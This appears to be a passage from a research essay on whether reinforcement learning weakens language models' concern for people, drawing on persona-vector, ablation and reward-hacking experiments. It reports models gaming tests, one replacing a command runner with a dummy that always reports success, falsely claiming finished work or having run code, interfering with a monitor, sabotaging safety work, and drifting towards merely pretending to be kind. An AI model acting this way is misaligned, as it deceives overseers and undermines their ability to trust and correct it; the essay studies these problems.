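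A developer who penalises flattery might also reduce a model's warmth unintentionally. Strengthening the "loving" vector made the model more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, and weakening it made the model more honest but harsher. If the penalty did reduce warmth, training would be actively overwriting the model's concern for people through the circuits that concern shares with flattery.

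Developers can look for some of these changes before training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how persona vectors can flag training examples likely to change a model's character. The method compares an example's activations with those of the base model along the direction of a trait. It could reveal a consistent push against kindness in a set of coding solutions, but it would not detect a readout that weakens from disuse.

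### Experiments that would show real sharing

Finding that a feature is active during both coding and a conversation about grief isn't enough, because the model may not use it for the code. A better test would remove the feature and measure task skill and concern separately. If v is the feature's direction, with length 1, and a is the layer's activation, the researchers would replace a with

a − (a · v)v

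and leave everything else unchanged. A suitable feature would be the one for the *other* speaker's distress. The researchers should measure how well the model solves programming problems, interprets vague requests, predicts an upset person's reply and responds to that person. They should also remove unrelated features of similar strength, to check that the effect isn't general damage of the kind that Wu and colleagues found.

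| What gets worse after removal | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Prediction, concern and task skill | The task uses a feature that concern depends on, so the reward could maintain it |
| Prediction and concern, but not task skill | The feature is shared, but this task gives it no protection |
| Prediction and task skill, but not concern | Concern depends on other features |

The results would probably differ between tasks. Removing the feature might make the model considerably worse at negotiation without harming its solutions to sorting problems. The researchers would also have to find the feature's direction separately for each character the model plays, since a model may encode the same trait in several ways.

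They would then need to repeat the test on the helping readout, which could be the "loving" direction just before the assistant's reply. If removing that direction made replies to distressed users colder but left task skill unchanged, training on those tasks would create no pressure to preserve it.

Lu and colleagues measured how one intervention affected both harmful answers and skills. Whenever a model's activation along the Assistant Axis fell below a normal level, they raised it back to that level. This cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Harmfulness and skill can therefore change separately to some extent. But the method leaves normal activations alone, so it doesn't show what would happen if researchers removed the Assistant Axis completely.

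Removing a feature shows whether a model uses it now, but the protection argument depends on whether training would restore the feature if it weakened. Researchers could test this by weakening the distress feature by 20% and continuing to train the model on one kind of task. They would train a second weakened copy on the same problems with coin-flip rewards and no clipping, to show how much the feature changes without a useful signal. If the feature recovered only under the real reward, the task would be maintaining it. If the model's concern for people in distress recovered too, the task would also be maintaining that disposition. If the feature recovered but the model still responded coldly to people in distress, training would be maintaining its understanding of people but not its concern for them.

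## What has been observed in models after large-scale reinforcement learning

The strongest released models have probably gone through more reinforcement learning than the models in any public experiment on forgetting. But their developers rarely release a version trained without it, and they usually train for good character as well. So observing such a model can show that a disposition is still there, but rarely what strengthened or weakened it.

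### Text outside the chat format

Post-training consists mostly of conversations, so it makes little use of a model's ability to continue other kinds of text. Marks and colleagues report that models retain this ability well. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat markers, the model produced the rest of a programming notebook file, as if the request were a line inside it. In their experience, such continuations look very similar to those of a model without post-training.

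This is a rare look at a mostly unused ability in a leading model. But the evidence consists of examples rather than measurements, so a modest decline would go unnoticed. If Anthropic mixed ordinary text into the later training, the ability was also still being used. And continuing a file doesn't test whether the model still responds kindly to people.

Marks and colleagues also found exceptions. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user is about to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the assistant gets a probability problem, and if it lands tails, the assistant must write a program for poisoning a city's water. When the model continued the *user's* words, it chose "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the outcome leading to its preferred task, while the model before post-training usually gave each outcome a probability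 of about 50%. Sonnet 4.5 also changed the subject whenever it had to continue a list of instructions for making anthrax.

Post-training can therefore change how a model behaves in kinds of text that it rarely includes. In these cases, an aversion to harm that the models had acted on during training spread to new contexts.

### Human habits that nobody seems to reward

Released models also keep habits from human text that developers had no obvious reason to reward. Marks and colleagues mention that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why people crave sugar. OpenAI's o3 has claimed to run code on its own MacBook Pro. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seems to get worse when it does.

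These are some of the closest examples of unexercised dispositions in released models. Gemini's panic persists even though it may lower the model's performance. The examples don't show how common these habits were before reinforcement learning, so the habits may have become rarer. Training may also have encouraged some of them. For instance, human-written example answers could easily contain "our bodies", and a claim to have run the code could make an answer more convincing to a grader.

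Developers scaled up post-training substantially in 2025, but Marks and colleagues had the impression that treating an assistant as a human-like character still predicted its behaviour just as well. They do expect much heavier post-training to make models less like the ones they started from. Training for tasks with no human counterpart, such as interpreting industrial sensor data, might make assistants less human-like. Text about earlier AI assistants could have the opposite effect, because new models learn what an assistant is like from it.

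Their impression is about how well the theory predicts behaviour, not whether models stay kind. A model that had gradually become a colder character could still be easy to predict.

### Rising scores for beneficial traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI built a test of beneficial traits such as truthfulness and fairness, using realistic conversations in twelve domains. The average score rose from o3 (April 2025) to GPT-5 Thinking (August 2025), and again to GPT-5.5 Thinking (April 2026).

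Two of the fifteen traits in the training data come close to concern for people: protecting people's safety and dignity while helping with a task, and recognising the state a user is in. But the test covers only seven traits and includes neither of these. The closest trait it does cover is noticing imbalances of power and protecting the weaker party.

The rising scores can't test passive decay, because OpenAI probably trained these traits or close relatives of them. If long training on code lowered a model's truthfulness score by 5 points and other training raised it by 15, the score would rise by 10, hiding the loss. Jagadeesh and colleagues take the trend as a sign that OpenAI's training was already moving models towards many of these traits. Newer models are also more capable, which may help them with difficult judgements.

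One of their experiments comes closer to a test. They trained two copies of a model with the same amount of computation, one on OpenAI's standard mix and the other with 5% of that mix replaced by conversations that rewarded the traits. The first scored 0.406 for the traits and the second scored 0.607. They report no trait score for the model before this training, so we can't tell whether the standard mix weakened the traits (from 0.45, for example) or strengthened them (from 0.35, for example).

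A third copy trained on the same added conversations but was rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not significantly outperform the standard copy on any of ten evaluations, whereas the copy rewarded for the traits improved on seven. So encountering situations that call for a trait did little to strengthen it unless the reward depended on the trait.

In OpenAI's mid-training experiments, which included no safety training, scores on one test rose as reinforcement learning continued. The test presents hard choices that require sustained concern for human well-being, so the rise is evidence against a rapid loss of that concern. But the test also gives credit for considering long-term consequences, so a model could score higher just by reasoning more carefully.

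### Cheating without a wider change in character

Reinforcement learning can damage honesty when the reward favours cheating. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, on programming tasks with tests that a model could cheat. They used only reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty, and didn't teach the models about the loopholes beforehand. Both models learned to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning and learned to replace the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success.

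The cheating carried over to some new tasks, especially in programming, but the models' wider character hardly changed. On six tests for behaviour such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious people, misbehaviour stayed close to zero, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with a monitor, as it had before the training. The researchers then added a prompt saying that cheating was evil, hoping that disobeying it would corrupt the models' character more broadly. Cheating briefly became less common and then rose again, with almost no wider effect.

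Earlier experiments had found more damage. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe models that read documents about such cheats and then learned to use them in reinforcement learning. At about the time they learned to cheat, these models also began trying to sabotage safety work. Kimi and GPT-OSS can also become broadly misaligned, after supervised fine-tuning. The documents may have taught the earlier models to associate cheating with a malicious character, but differences in the models, tasks and length of training could also explain the results.

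In the 2026 experiment, training apparently overwrote honesty where it rewarded dishonesty and left most other dispositions unchanged. But the tests would mainly detect a model that had become malicious, and could easily miss one that had become slightly less considerate.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes similar problems in everyday use. Current models often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on difficult or large tasks. Rewards for work that looks complete would explain this better than disuse would, since disuse should mainly weaken honesty in situations that training rarely covers.

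According to Qureshi, the AI researcher Owain Evans guesses that most sophisticated goal-directed behaviour in models works through human-like characters, but that reward hacking may come from a motivation not fully integrated into the assistant character. If so, a model could cheat on tests and still be kind in conversation.

### Mixed languages as a natural experiment

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training provides a natural experiment on whether a model's reasoning stays readable when readability isn't rewarded. The reward depended only on a correct final answer and the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

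If mixing languages had no effect on the reward, the mixing could be random drift. If it helped the model find answers, readable reasoning slightly lowered the reward, and training discouraged it. When training R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

The lower performance suggests that writing readably made the model slightly worse at solving problems, but the extra reward could also have interfered with learning in another way. GRPO takes the difference between each answer's reward and its group's average, then divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all 16 answers in a group are correct, small differences in language therefore cause full-sized updates, which may disturb what the model has learned about solving problems.

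Weight decay can't explain the mixing, because it would have shrunk an unused weight by well under 1% over the run's 10,400 steps.

R1-Zero's training included a weak KL penalty, but DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed change without tying the model to its original behaviour. If a habit became 3% less common in each 400-step period, it would be less than half as common by the end of the run.

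*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that during GRPO training, models' reasoning reverted to the language that dominated their pretraining, and performance in less common languages fell sharply. Random drift wouldn't consistently favour the dominant language. The models may reason better in that language, or training may amplify whatever habit is already most common, as in the experiments where random rewards increased a model's use of code.

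This kind of training also has more opportunities to change how readable a model's reasoning is than to change its concern for people, because the model writes out reasoning every time it attempts a problem, and the reward can affect the language it uses.

### What forecasters expect from heavier training

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects reinforcement learning to gradually distort an assistant's character, with the effect becoming significant as this training comes to use more computation than pretraining. Kokotajlo expects the character to change continuously from the original but eventually to resemble no character in the pretraining text.

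Computation is a poor measure of how much a model changes. Reinforcement learning uses much of its computation to generate attempts, and its updates are far smaller than those in pretraining. A run that uses as much computation as pretraining could therefore change the weights much less.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that current language models are basically fine, mostly because they learned by imitating people. He expects reinforcement learning to shape models more over time, and imitation to shape them less. He also thinks competition would favour AI systems that are determined and willing to bend rules. His main concern, though, is a future kind of AI that doesn't learn by imitating people at all.

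Byrnes also doubts that a language model could stay kind while it kept learning without limit and inventing one new field after another. Byrnes is sceptical that language models can learn this way at all. If they could, a growing share of their training would come from some measure of success, which would dilute the kindness learned from human text. This dilution would partly be passive decay, but the pressure towards ruthlessness would actively overwrite the kindness, because ruthless behaviour would earn more reward.

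*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* gives an argument that applies more directly to unused dispositions. Many different motives can lead to the same rewarded actions, so the reward wouldn't correct a drift in a model's character from being nice to only pretending to be. But this doesn't show that anything would make the character drift very far.

### Character training alongside other training

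One reply to Byrnes is that developers can devote a fixed share of training to rewarding good character for as long as the model learns, so later learning can't dilute character training to nothing. A model's existing values may also affect how it interprets new experience, which could reinforce them. One proponent thinks this is more likely than not to keep AI systems nice, but accepts that long reinforcement learning could break their character.

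The OpenAI experiments give this reply some support. In one run, Jagadeesh and colleagues limited the 5% of beneficial-trait data to health conversations. The model still did better than the standard copy on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A small amount of practice can therefore improve behaviour well beyond the situations practised. A drawback of training on all the domains was that refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

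Byrnes objects that character training itself depends on what the model learned from people. A common method has the model generate answers after statements such as "I will be honest", then trains it on those answers. This works because people who write such statements usually go on to be honest. If they always went on to lie, the same method would train the model to lie. The further a model moves from its pretrained state, the less reason to expect the method to work.

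Developers could instead use a separate judge that never changes. But the model might learn to fool the judge if the training is strong, and weak training might not reverse a large drift. Byrnes's objection is stronger for unlimited learning than for current reinforcement learning, which seems to leave most of what a model learned in pretraining intact.

DeepSeek included general conversations and rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning. It found that training longer with these rewards could lead the model to exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

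In a June 2026 summary by Jagadeesh and colleagues, OpenAI says it includes health data in several stages of training. It has also observed that models trained on a lot of this data do especially well on new tests of alignment and safety.

The choice of training material matters too. Anthropic found that training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not on broader ones. The constitution documents and stories that Kutasov and colleagues used had a wider effect.

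*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* proposes alternating between training on instructions and training on reasoning, to protect the assistant's character while its abilities grow. It also warns that this could split the character if good behaviour prevents higher rewards. A model might then stay considerate in conversation but become ruthless when working on a task.
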